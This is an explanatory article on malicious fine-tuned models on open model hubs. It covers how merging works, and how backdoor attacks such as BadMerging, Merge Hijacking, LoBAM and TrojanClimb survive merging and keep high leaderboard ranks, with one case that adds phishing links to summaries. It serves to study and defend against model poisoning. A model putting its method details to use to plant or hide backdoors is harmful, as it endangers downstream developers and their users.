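# Malicious fine-tuned models on open model platforms: how a high benchmark score gets them adopted and merged, and how to check them

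## Background: fine-tuned models, merging and backdoors

A malicious fine-tuned model does its advertised task well but also carries a harmful behaviour that its publisher has hidden in it. Anyone can upload such a model to an open platform. Other developers may then download it and use it in their own products or combine it with other models, often because it scored well on a public benchmark. Research on hidden behaviours in neural networks goes back to at least 2017. Research on what happens to these behaviours when developers combine several models into one dates from about 2024.

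### Base models, fine-tuned models and hubs

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output, and training sets those weights. The first and most expensive round of training produces a base model from a large, general collection of text or images. Further training on a smaller collection, such as legal questions or satellite photographs, turns the base model into a fine-tuned model. The two models normally share an architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

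Some developers publish a fine-tune as an adapter instead of a full set of weights. They leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which the user loads on top. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique, the extra weights are pairs of small matrices, and the product of each pair is a change to one of the base model's large matrices. A user can permanently add those changes to the base model, so a small adapter file can alter a model's behaviour much as a full fine-tune does.

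A model hub is an open platform where anyone can upload and download models. The largest is Hugging Face. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. By September, when Nvidia agreed to buy the company, the platform had more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies, according to Nvidia's chief executive Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

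A repository typically holds the weight files, a configuration file that describes the architecture, and a model card that describes the model. Everything in the card is the publisher's own claim, including the base model, licence, task and benchmark results that its header can list. Cards are also often short or missing. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that about a third had no card, and that a derived model's card was on average roughly half as long as that of the model it was derived from.

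Visitors can sort models by downloads or likes, but most models have almost no likes. Among 967,002 repositories at least six months old and at least 300 MiB, Wu and colleagues found that only 66,909 (about 7%) had two or more likes. A strong benchmark score is therefore one of the few ways an unknown publisher can stand out.

People download other people's fine-tuned models mainly to save computation and data. According to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), training an image network from scratch takes weeks on many processors, while adapting an existing one takes a few hours on a single processor. Adapting a network still requires suitable examples of the task, and a small firm may have no labelled medical scans or court rulings to use.

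Models derived from one another form family trees. In Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, IBM's base model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants, and its tree ran to five generations. Many were quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of Hugging Face downloads to models produced by at least two successive rounds of derivation. Anyone who downloads such a model depends on several successive publishers and may know only the last one.

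### How merging works

Model merging lets a developer make one model for several tasks without gathering every task's dataset and training on them all together. The developer downloads several models fine-tuned from the same base and combines their weights by arithmetic, usually without further training.

The calculation starts from the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined as the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. It records how far, and in which direction, fine-tuning moved each weight. Many merging methods then fit one formula:

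> merged weights = base weights + the sum of (merging coefficient × task vector) over all the models

The merging coefficient, often written λ, sets how much of a model's change goes into the merged model. A coefficient of 0 leaves the model out. If there is only one task vector and its coefficient is 1, the result is the fine-tuned model itself.

Take two fine-tuned models, A and B, with three invented weights each.

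| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Task vector of A | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Task vector of B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Merged, both coefficients 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Merged, both coefficients 0.3 | 0.62 | −0.05 | 1.03 |

Fine-tuning raised A's first weight by 0.40 and left B's unchanged. With coefficients of 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.00 = 0.70, so half of A's change remains. With coefficients of 0.3, only 0.12 of the 0.40 remains. On the third weight, the two models' changes have opposite signs and nearly cancel out.

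The common methods differ in how they set the coefficients and what they do about such conflicts:

- Simple averaging gives each of N models the coefficient 1/N, which makes every merged weight the plain mean of the models' weights (the 0.5 row above).
- Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, adds up the task vectors and multiplies the sum by one coefficient, which the developer picks by trying values on held-out data.
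- TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, resets the smallest changes to zero, chooses for each weight the direction with the greater total movement, and averages only the changes that go that way.

Ignoring the trimming step, TIES would discard A's −0.20 for the third weight above, because B's +0.30 is larger in magnitude. The merged task vector would be 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. Yadav and colleagues set the TIES coefficient to 1 when they had no data for tuning, which would add A's change to the first weight in full. They give 0.4 as the recommended value for task arithmetic. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) used 0.3 for both methods. The same change can therefore be added to one merged model in full and to another at only 30% of its size.

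Merging works only between closely related models. According to Yadav and colleagues, the weights of models fine-tuned from the same base can often be combined directly because the models share part of their training. They also cite earlier work in which naively blending two networks with entirely separate training histories caused a catastrophic loss of accuracy. Merging related models still loses some accuracy. In the image experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, a merge of two models kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialists on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. A developer who expects a loss of that size has little reason to suspect a model that lowers the merged model's accuracy by another point.

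In another experiment, Ilharco and colleagues tried to improve a language model they had fine-tuned on four text-classification tasks. They found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, tried adding the task vector of each, and kept the model and coefficient that did best on held-out data. This raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. The experiment was research on merging, not security, but a developer who followed the same procedure would merge in an outside model based only on its score.

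### Backdoors, triggers and the two measurements

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a visual pattern, a word or some other condition the attacker chooses. In a well-known example, Gu and colleagues trained a network to recognise American road signs. It classified them correctly, but classified a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. When the trigger was a yellow Post-it note, the backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than one percentage point.

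A backdoored model's utility is its performance on ordinary inputs, which is what benchmarks measure. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. For example, if a sign-reading network correctly identifies 960 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, its utility is 96%. If it reads 190 of 200 stop signs with the sticker as speed limits, its attack success rate is 95%. A network without the backdoor, trained on the same photographs, might also score 96% on the ordinary ones, so a tester who did not know about the sticker could not tell the two networks apart by their scores.

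Gu and colleagues describe the victim as a user who accepts a model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some target. The attacker never sees this set, but because it contains no triggers, a backdoored model that is good at its task will pass.

The easiest way to see how one network can do both jobs is to imagine two networks. The first classifies the sign, the second looks only for the sticker, and a final step lets the second overrule the first. An attacker who must deliver a model with a given architecture cannot add a second network, so they have to find weights that make the single network behave like the pair. Gu and colleagues did this by mixing examples that contained the trigger and had false labels into the training data.

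Backdoors in language models follow the same pattern. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a rare two-letter string in the prompt as the trigger and a single fixed word as the response. The word was a harmless stand-in, and an attacker could train the model to produce different text. The paper measured utility by comparing the backdoored model's score on clean inputs with that of a clean model made for the same task. Someone who downloads a single published model cannot make this comparison.

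### Weights and files

A backdoor differs from malware, although a downloaded model can contain either. Malware is code that runs on the downloader's computer. Some older formats for saving weights, especially Python's pickle format, can execute commands when a program loads the file, and some repositories include their own scripts. The damage begins when the file is loaded or the script runs, regardless of how well the model answers questions.

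A backdoor is stored in a model's weights and contains no code, so a malware scanner will not detect it. In the attack of Gu and colleagues, the architecture stays exactly as the user specified, so the malicious file has the same number and arrangement of weights as a clean one, and only their values differ. Storing the weights in safetensors, a format that holds numbers and no executable code, prevents code from running when the file is loaded, but it does not change the values and so does not remove a backdoor. Testing a model's answers, however thoroughly, will not reveal a command that ran when the file was opened. The downloader needs both to scan the file and to test the model, because a clean result from one check is no evidence about the other.

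### From upload to trigger

Zhang and colleagues worked out how merging can carry a backdoor into somebody else's system. In the first of their two scenarios the attacker publishes a backdoored model on an open platform and shows that it has the best utility, and the creator of a merged model downloads it together with models from other publishers. The route has six steps:

1. The attacker takes a public base model and fine-tunes it for some useful task, training in the backdoor along the way.
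2. The attacker uploads the model to a hub and advertises its strong score. The score can be perfectly genuine.
3. A developer who needs a model for that task compares the candidates, perhaps on a leaderboard, and downloads this one.
4. The developer merges it with other fine-tunes of the same base.
5. The merged model does well on ordinary test inputs, and the developer puts it into service or publishes it in turn.
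6. Someone who knows the trigger places it in an input, and the merged model gives the attacker's chosen output.

The attacker in this threat model (the formal statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do) is fairly weak. The attacker has full control of one model, including its training data, its training procedure and the trigger. The other contributors are honest. The attacker does not know their tasks, the merging method or the coefficients. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the merging formula to separate the two sides:

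> merged weights = base weights + the honest models' contribution + (attacker's coefficient × attacker's task vector)

The attacker chooses only the last task vector. The base weights are public, and the developer who merges the models chooses everything else. If model A in the worked example were malicious, its maker would have set the changes of 0.40, 0.00 and −0.20 without knowing whether the first would add 0.12, 0.20 or 0.40 to the merged model's weight, or that another model would change the third weight in the opposite direction. The unknown coefficient alone defeated most older backdoors, which weaken when it is small. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to work across the range from 0 to 1.

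The attacker has two goals, effectiveness and utility. Effectiveness means that the merged model responds to the trigger. Utility means that the published model is about as accurate as a clean model for the same task, and that the merged model is about as accurate on every task as one made entirely from clean parts. The attacker has therefore prepared for a developer who measures accuracy both before and after the merge.

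A malicious model can affect tasks other than the one it was published for. Zhang and colleagues call an attack on the model's own task "on-task" and an attack on another contributor's task "off-task". In one of their illustrations, the attacker supplies a model for classifying everyday objects, and an honest contributor supplies one for traffic signs. The merged model classifies a 120 km/h sign that carries the trigger as a stop sign. The attacker needs a few pictures of the target class (stop signs) but no knowledge of the other classes in the traffic-sign task. Testing a merged model only on the suspect model's task would miss an off-task attack.

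Yuan and colleagues applied almost the same threat model to language models. Their attacker uploads one model to a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub and knows the base model, but does not know how many other models the user will merge, what tasks they are for or which merging method the user will choose. The attack is easier than with images in one respect. A language model can produce the same fixed text whatever the task, so the attacker does not have to guess which answers the other tasks allow.

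In the second scenario of Zhang and colleagues, several companies each train a model on private data and pool the models without uploading them publicly, and one of the companies is dishonest. The developer who merges the models knows who supplied each one but cannot inspect the data it was trained on.

The threat model assumes that a developer will pick the model with the best score, and the search through 427 public models shows that this assumption is reasonable. Laufer and colleagues found merges to be considerably rarer on Hugging Face than fine-tunes, adapters or quantized copies, so a malicious upload may well never be merged. The simpler danger is that a developer deploys the downloaded model as it is, which skips the fourth step and leaves the backdoor at full strength.

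## Choosing a model: why the best benchmark score says little about safety

A malicious model does no harm until somebody chooses it, and the attacks described so far assume that developers choose the model with the best benchmark score. This may overstate how much the score matters, because developers also consider popularity, colleagues' advice and their own trials. But all of these criteria, including the score, depend mainly on how a model behaves on ordinary inputs, so a model whose only fault is a backdoor can do well on all of them.

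### How people choose

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners who publish and reuse models on Hugging Face. In the process they typically described, an engineer first decides whether an existing model could do the job and picks some candidates from the hub. The engineer then downloads a few, fine-tunes them, compares them on the task and deploys the one that performs best. Most of the 12 used popularity to pick candidates, and one said a model with many downloads was a good place to start.

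Nine of the 12 interviewees complained that a model's claimed accuracy or speed often differed from its actual performance. Only three mentioned security or privacy risks. The interviewers approached the platform's most prolific publishers, who probably know more about such risks than the average downloader.

In August 2022, benchmark scores on model cards were too scarce to be the main basis for choosing a model. In a snapshot of 63,182 models that Jiang and colleagues took that month, no type of task had machine-readable results for more than 17% of its models. Other publishers gave results in the text of the card, or cited a research paper without confirming that they had uploaded the model the paper tested.

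More recent data also suggest that a listed score does little to make a model popular. Wu and colleagues compared the most popular 10% of their 66,909 models with the least popular 80%. When popularity was measured by downloads, popular models' cards had a median length of 451 words, against 234 for unpopular ones. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. The two groups differed negligibly in whether the card's metadata listed benchmark results. The comparison shows only correlation, and it misses results in the card's text. An attacker can write a long card with working code examples as easily as an honest publisher can.

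The most direct evidence on leaderboards is *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), which interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Seven also recognised that a company can train a model to do well on a fixed benchmark. According to the paper, all eight still used rankings as "weak priors" to roughly narrow the search. That is hard to reconcile with five of them barely knowing of leaderboards, and the paper's own tally of interview topics lists only three people who used a leaderboard as a filter. The sample is small and academic, and some participants were choosing between commercial services. People who merge models as a hobby may pay far more attention to rankings.

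Popularity is no better than a benchmark score as evidence of safety, and it can be poor evidence even of quality. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that a German sentiment classifier ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by F1, a common measure of classification accuracy, on one of the paper's test sets. However, an attacker cannot count on a malicious model becoming popular. Of the 253,561 Hugging Face models with a model card in the *PTMPicker* (2025) data, 87,022 (34%) had no downloads in the previous month.

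A colleague's recommendation adds some protection if they know the publisher, but very little if they have only used the model and liked its answers, because they have almost certainly never typed the trigger.

### Merging by score

Someone who merges models can hand the choice over to a procedure. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging the weights of several models that share a base and a task, and called the result a soup. In their main version, the greedy soup, a program decides which models to include:

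1. Measure every model's accuracy on a held-out validation set, and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Put the best model in the soup.
3. Average in the next model on the list, and measure the accuracy of the new average on the same validation set.
4. Keep the new model if accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise take it out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list.

Here is how the procedure would treat four models with invented scores.

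| Model tried | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the soup with it | Decision | Soup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.0% | 81.0% | Keep | A |
| B | 80.6% | 81.5% | Keep | A, B |
| C | 80.1% | 81.2% | Take out | A, B |
| D | 79.4% | 81.5% | Keep | A, B, D |

Suppose model A has a backdoor. It enters the soup first because it has the highest score, and no later step can remove it. Now suppose the backdoor is in model D. D doesn't improve the soup's accuracy, but it stays because the rule requires only that accuracy does not fall. A malicious model can therefore get in without having the highest score or improving accuracy. At every step, the developer measures only accuracy on ordinary validation inputs.

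The procedure is popular because it can improve accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues applied it to 72 fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP and reached 81.03% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 80.38% for the best single model and 79.97% for a plain average of all 72. They had trained all 72 models themselves and had no reason to suspect any of them. The same kind of rule becomes dangerous when a developer applies it to strangers' models, as Ilharco and colleagues did when they searched through 427 public models.

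Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models on Hugging Face, have complained about test-set contamination when many people choose models to merge by score. A model is contaminated in this way when its training data include questions from the benchmark. It can then partly remember the answers, so its score overstates its ability.

One user's report, *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed the models with 7 billion weights that scored above a particular uncontaminated one. All of them appeared to be contaminated, several because their makers had merged in the same contaminated model, sometimes through successive merges. *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* traced questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark to two training datasets. According to the post, many high-scoring models had been trained on those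 datasets or descended from models that had. In *Brainstorming*, a third user complained that merged and further-tuned models now held the top ranks. The leaderboard hid merged models by default, however, and gate369, whose own merges had reached top positions, objected to this in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*.

These are users' reports, not audits, and none alleges a backdoor. They do suggest that people chose models to merge from the top of the ranking, and that a defect in one upload passed through several rounds of merging. Selection by score favoured contamination because it raised the scores of the models that inherited it. A backdoor would spread less easily because it does not raise the score. People would have to want the model for another reason, and the backdoor would have to survive the averaging.

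### Why a benchmark misses a trigger

A benchmark can reveal a backdoor only if some of its test items contain the trigger. Suppose that a trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million and that the benchmark has 10,000 items drawn at random from ordinary inputs. The expected number of triggered items is

> 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01

and the chance that the benchmark contains at least one is

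> 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A tester would need about a hundred such benchmarks to expect one triggered item. A single benchmark would need about three million items to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

More frequent triggers turn up more often but barely change the score.

| Frequency of the trigger | Expected number in 10,000 items | Chance of at least one | Average loss of accuracy if every triggered answer is wrong |
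|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 percentage points |

Even a backdoor trigger that appears in ten of a benchmark's 10,000 items lowers the score by only 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the variation due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 10,000 random items has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. To find the trigger, a tester would have to read the individual wrong answers and notice that ten of them had something in common.

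The calculation favors the defender because it assumes the attacker picks the trigger without seeing the test. If the benchmark is public, the attacker can search it and choose a trigger that does not occur in it. The chance of detection is then zero, however long the benchmark is.

A benchmark can also miss harmful behaviour that needs no rare trigger and appears often, if it changes the output in ways that don't affect the score. Both kinds of failure occur in the largest experiment on leaderboards and malicious models.

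### TrojanClimb: poisoned models that keep or improve their rank

*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker can train a harmful behaviour into a model and still give it a competitive rank. Its method, TrojanClimb, trains a model for up to four goals at once: the harmful behaviour, good general performance, a good benchmark score and, where people vote on models, an output that the attacker can recognise.

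They first compared the rules of 24 leaderboards for generative models and related systems. Some rank models by benchmark score. Others show users two anonymous outputs, ask which is better and rank the models by the votes. The table below counts their entries.

| | Benchmark leaderboards | Voting leaderboards | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Evaluation data public | 10 | 7 | 17 |
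| Open to submissions | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Both public data and open submission | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The count treats each type of model separately, so the company Artificial Analysis accounts for five of the 24. The eight benchmark leaderboards with both public data and open submission are the easiest for an attacker to exploit. One of them, the MTEB leaderboard for text-embedding models, accepted scores that submitters had calculated themselves.

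The comparison describes the leaderboards as of mid-2025, so readers should check a leaderboard's current state before relying on it. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the creators of the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the eight, declared it obsolete in 2025 because its six benchmarks did not cover newer reasoning and agentic abilities.

Suri and colleagues then modified four kinds of public model. One kind, the text-embedding model, turns texts into lists of numbers so that a search system can find the documents closest to a query. The other three generate text, speech and images. The table gives each model's attack success rate and benchmark rank before and after the malicious training.

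| Kind of model | Hidden behaviour | Attack success, before → after | Rank, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | Prefers negative documents when the query mentions Amazon | 18.2% → 97.7% | 57 → 26 |
| Text embedding | Prefers documents that contain a chosen web address | 18.5% → 93.5% | 57 → 34 |
| Text generation | Adds a phishing link to summaries of product reviews | 0.0% → 89.9% | 59 → 27 |
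| Text generation | Gives children's poems a US regional setting | 0.0% → 83.0% | 59 → 39 |
| Text to speech | Reads sentences that mention Amazon in a slow, sleepy voice | 16.9% → 98.7% | 15 → 20 |
| Text to image | Adds a Nike logo when the prompt contains "boy" | 0.9% → 96.9% | 6 → 4 |

The original models' scores of 17% to 19% do not indicate an earlier attack. In the speech test, for example, the attack counted as successful if the "Amazon" version of a sentence lasted longer than all four versions with other brand names. Any one of five versions will be the longest about 20% of the time by chance. The test does not measure whether a listener would notice the difference.

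Most of these behaviours are easy to trigger, because "Amazon" and "boy" are common words and summarising a product review is an ordinary task. The model was trained to apply its preference for a web address to any query, so that behaviour has no trigger and falls outside the usual definition of a backdoor.

The models still ranked well because the benchmarks measured other things. For text generation, the ranking used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, none of which involves summarizing a product review. For images, one of the two measures was the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. A picture of a boy in a Nike shirt still matches a prompt about a boy, so the logo does not lower the score, even if the word "boy" occurs in many of the test prompts.

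### What training on the test adds

The models that Suri and colleagues trained on a benchmark's own public data gained the most in rank. The two text-generation models trained on GPQA's 198 published questions rose by 32 and 20 places, and the two text-embedding models trained on MTEB's public data rose by 31 and 23. Most of the improvement came in the first few passes through the training data, so an attacker would not need much computing time.

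Without the test data, the results were much weaker. The speech benchmark's reference recordings are undisclosed, so the attackers could not train on them, and the model fell from 15th to 20th. The image model was also trained without benchmark data. It ranked 4th and the original 6th, but the original would be 5th if the poisoned copy were not on the list, so the actual gain was one place. On the second image measure, picture quality, the original came 2nd and the poisoned copy 8th.

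This pattern suggests that contamination produced the climb and that the hidden behaviour did not cause it, though the models and leaderboards also differ in other ways. If so, keeping a leaderboard's test data private can stop an attacker from climbing, but an attacker could still add a hidden behaviour to a good model and keep roughly the same rank, as with the speech model, which lost only five places.

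A very high score can look suspicious. In an undated post on Hugging Face's forum, *Malicious code at top of huggingface leaderboard?*, a user pointed out that the model then leading MTEB had 1.5 billion weights but scored far better than models with 7 billion. It came as a pickle file, and its model card included instructions to allow the repository's own code to run. The post offered no evidence that the model was malicious, and a small model can lead legitimately. A careful attacker would avoid such attention, and Suri and colleagues describe how one could aim for a chosen rank below the top, so a good but unremarkable score is no reassurance.

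A developer can detect inflated scores by testing the model on private questions. A model that has memorised GPQA will probably do no better on unseen questions than the model it was fine-tuned from, so the developer may reject it. The practitioners Jiang and colleagues interviewed routinely ran such tests. These tests are an obstacle for an attacker who relies on contamination alone. But a private test set of ordinary inputs, like a public one, won't reveal harmful behaviour that only unusual inputs trigger.

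Voting leaderboards avoid the problem of memorised answers, and all eight researchers in the study by Sadeghi and colleagues preferred them. But an attacker who can recognise their own model's outputs in an anonymous comparison can vote for it or organise others to do so. In local simulations with 13 or 14 models, Suri and colleagues identified the poisoned language and speech models almost without error. A high rank therefore also depends on how well the operator can detect organised voting.

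### From a high rank to a download

The experiments by Suri and colleagues only partly support their claim that leaderboards can be used to distribute malicious models on a large scale. For ethical reasons, they submitted no models and instead calculated where each would have ranked, so nobody knows whether a leaderboard's staff or users would have noticed something wrong. For text generation, they used the OpenCompass leaderboard, which they list as closed to submissions, and ranked models on GPQA alone.

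No poisoned model reached first place. In the main tables, the best ranks on existing leaderboards are 20th, 26th and 27th. The poisoned image generator ranked 4th, but on a list of 12 models that the researchers compiled because they knew of no public benchmark leaderboard for image generators. According to an appendix, the text-embedding model rose from 23rd to 3rd in the first round of training, which conflicts with the main result of 57th to 26th. The discrepancy matters because users would find a model in 3rd place much more easily than one in 26th.

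The experiments also involved no users. Instead of evidence about adoption, the paper gives one month of Hugging Face download figures, collected in May 2025. Fine-tuned derivatives accounted for 22.29% of text-generation downloads and quantized copies for another 15.04%. In total, derivatives received about 83 million of the 220 million downloads.

The opportunity is smaller for other types of model. Fine-tuned derivatives made up 7.68% of text-to-image downloads, 2.69% of text-to-speech downloads, and only 0.30% of downloads in feature extraction, the closest category to text embedding. So although the text-embedding attack produced one of the largest gains in rank, people rarely download fine-tuned derivatives in that field.

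Download counts do not record how users found a model, and publishers can inflate them. The paper cites Dolphin, a model with nearly 1.5 million downloads that month and no institution behind it, as an example of how quickly a model can spread once it is prominent on leaderboards. It gives no evidence that a leaderboard caused those downloads, which could also have come from other users' recommendations.

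In another of its examples, an individual's quantized copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads in May 2025, almost as many as the 316,000 of Microsoft's own version. Users of such a copy probably want the original model in a smaller file and have no need to compare scores. This suggests a simpler route for an attacker, who can publish a convenient version of a trusted model and benefit from the original's reputation without appearing on a leaderboard.

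## How a hidden behaviour survives merging

Merging should weaken a backdoor because the merged model receives only a fraction of the attacker's task vector. That fraction is 30% with a coefficient of 0.3, or about 17% in a plain average of six models.

### Why merging weakens an ordinary backdoor

This protection works against older backdoors. Zhang and colleagues tested four of them on image models, each time merging one backdoored model with five clean ones. The backdoored model classified everyday objects, and the clean ones classified cars, scenes, satellite photographs, traffic signs and pets. The table shows the attack success rate on the attacker's task.

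| Attack | Before merging | After task arithmetic | Range over five merging methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 4.99% | 1.2% to 5.0% |
| Label-Consistent | 89.49% | 0.68% | 0.0% to 0.7% |
| TrojanNN | 100% | 8.36% | 1.6% to 8.4% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 20.88% | 5.4% to 28.3% |

BadNets is the attack that Gu and colleagues demonstrated on road signs. Even the most durable of the four stayed below 30%.

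The merging coefficient scales down the weight changes for useful skills as much as those for the backdoor, yet the merged model keeps most of the skills. This is probably because the skills require a smaller change in the model's behaviour. The base model already averaged 59% accuracy on the six tasks, and merging clean models raised that to about 77%. A backdoor has to make the model give one particular wrong answer to inputs it would mostly get right.

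Zhang and colleagues observed the weakening inside the network by varying the attacker's coefficient and plotting how the network represented images that contained the trigger. At a coefficient of 1, the images formed a tight cluster, which the model classified as the attacker's target. As the coefficient fell, the images spread apart, and at 0 each image's position matched its real content.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what this means for the output. Take the score that the model gives the attacker's target class, subtract the score it gives the correct class, and call the difference the margin. The attack works when the margin is positive. Suppose that the margin changes in a straight line with the coefficient:

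> margin = margin without the attacker's change + coefficient × effect of the full change

| Coefficient | Ordinary backdoor (−4 + 7 × coefficient) | Backdoor made for merging (0.5 + 2.5 × coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.3 | −1.9 | +1.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +1.75 |
| 1 | +3.0 | +3.0 |

The ordinary backdoor fails at any merging coefficient below 4/7 (about 0.57), a range that includes the values developers commonly use. The other backdoor works at every coefficient from 0 to 1. The two are equally strong in the uploaded model, where the coefficient is 1.

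### Why a careful backdoor survives

The results in the second column are possible because the attacker also chooses the trigger. At a coefficient of 0, the merged model contains none of the attacker's change, so nothing hidden in the uploaded weights can have any effect. But some visual patterns mislead even a clean model, and the attacker can look for one by studying the public base model. With such a pattern as the trigger, the hidden training needs to change less, and the backdoor can work at small coefficients as well as large ones. A network's behaviour does not change linearly with the coefficient, so a backdoor that works at 0 and at 1 may still fail at 0.3. BadMerging, the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed on this principle, therefore covers the values in between as well.

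Under the same conditions as the older attacks, BadMerging succeeded on 98.14% of triggered images after task arithmetic, and on 96.7% to 99.5% across the five merging methods. It needed both its special trigger and its specially trained backdoor. The trigger succeeded on only 18% of images when a clean model replaced the backdoored one, and the backdoor succeeded on only 22% with an ordinary trigger.

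A developer who measures accuracy after merging will not detect the backdoor. The backdoored merge averaged 76.39% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 76.51% for a merge of only clean models. With two of the other merging methods, the backdoored merge was slightly more accurate than the clean one.

Adding more honest models to a merge weakens the backdoor only a little. BadMerging's success rate was 100% in a merge of two tasks, 99.89% with four, 98.14% with six and 92.52% with eight. The coefficient was 0.3 throughout, so the decline must come from interference by the other models' changes. That interference is weak because models trained for different tasks change their weights in almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between the task vectors of different tasks averaged 0.042, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

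The more models are averaged, the smaller each one's coefficient. Zhang and colleagues also tested this effect by merging several models fine-tuned for the same task, as in a model soup. As models were added, the older attacks' success rate quickly fell to zero, while BadMerging's stayed above 90%.

Keeping the merge recipe secret is not much of a defence either. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack's success rate was 98.14% when the attacker knew nothing about the rest of the merge, and rose only to 100% when they gave the attacker the honest models' task vectors.

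The base model helps the attacker more than the recipe does. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) identifies open access to the base model as the root of the problem, and merging requires that access because every contributor has to start from the same weights. The paper treats a backdoor as its own task vector, the backdoored model's weights minus those of a clean model fine-tuned in the same way. Adding this vector to a model inserts the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. A developer who has downloaded only the backdoored model can't calculate the vector without the matching clean model.

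### Attacks on other contributors' tasks

The results so far concern the attacker's own task. BadMerging also works off-task, against the tasks that honest contributors supplied.

In the main test, the attacker again supplied the model for everyday objects, and an honest contributor supplied one that distinguishes 196 types of car. The attacker targeted one type, the Acura RL, and had five pictures of it. After task arithmetic, the merged model labelled 96.28% of triggered car pictures as an Acura RL with BadMerging, compared with 1.41% with BadNets. BadMerging's success rate ranged from 89% to 95% with the other merging methods. Zhang and colleagues also chose a target from each of the other four honest tasks, including the stop sign, and the success rate under task arithmetic was at least 99% every time.

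The attack was weakest on tasks with many similar classes. For another car, the Acura Integra Type R, success fell to 86.82%. Using a larger image model also lowered BadMerging's success by about 8 to 10 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger model, which has over three times as many weights, is better at recognising what a triggered image really shows.

Refusing the malicious model would remove only part of the danger. Even when the attacker contributed a clean model, the special trigger made the merged model label 48% of car pictures as an Acura RL. This happens because the trigger's pattern can mislead models derived from that public base, whoever trained them. The backdoor in the weights roughly doubled the attack's success rate.

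One upload can also contain many backdoors, so a developer who finds one trigger cannot assume it is the only one. Zhang and colleagues put up to 15 into a single model, each with its own trigger and target, some for the attacker's task and some for other people's. Average success fell only from 98.8% with 5 backdoors to 96.5% with 15.

### Backdoors in small adapters

BadMerging's attacker retrains the whole image-recognising part of the model. Many publishers train only a LoRA adapter, and *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the attack is much less effective when the attacker does the same. On the attacker's own task, its success rate fell from 98.56% with full fine-tuning to between 47% and 59% with adapters of various sizes. On another contributor's task, it fell from 98.27% to between 30% and 42%.

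The adapters changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did. Yin and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the weights of each malicious model and those of the base model (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). For attacks on the attacker's own task, the distance was 129 after full fine-tuning and between 4 and 8 with an adapter. Merging scaled this small change down further, and too little remained to trigger the wrong answer reliably.

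Their own attack, LoBAM, compensates by amplifying the harmful part of the change before the upload. It succeeded on about 98% of triggered images in most tests, but on 71% to 90% with AdaMerging, which learns a separate coefficient for each model from unlabelled examples.

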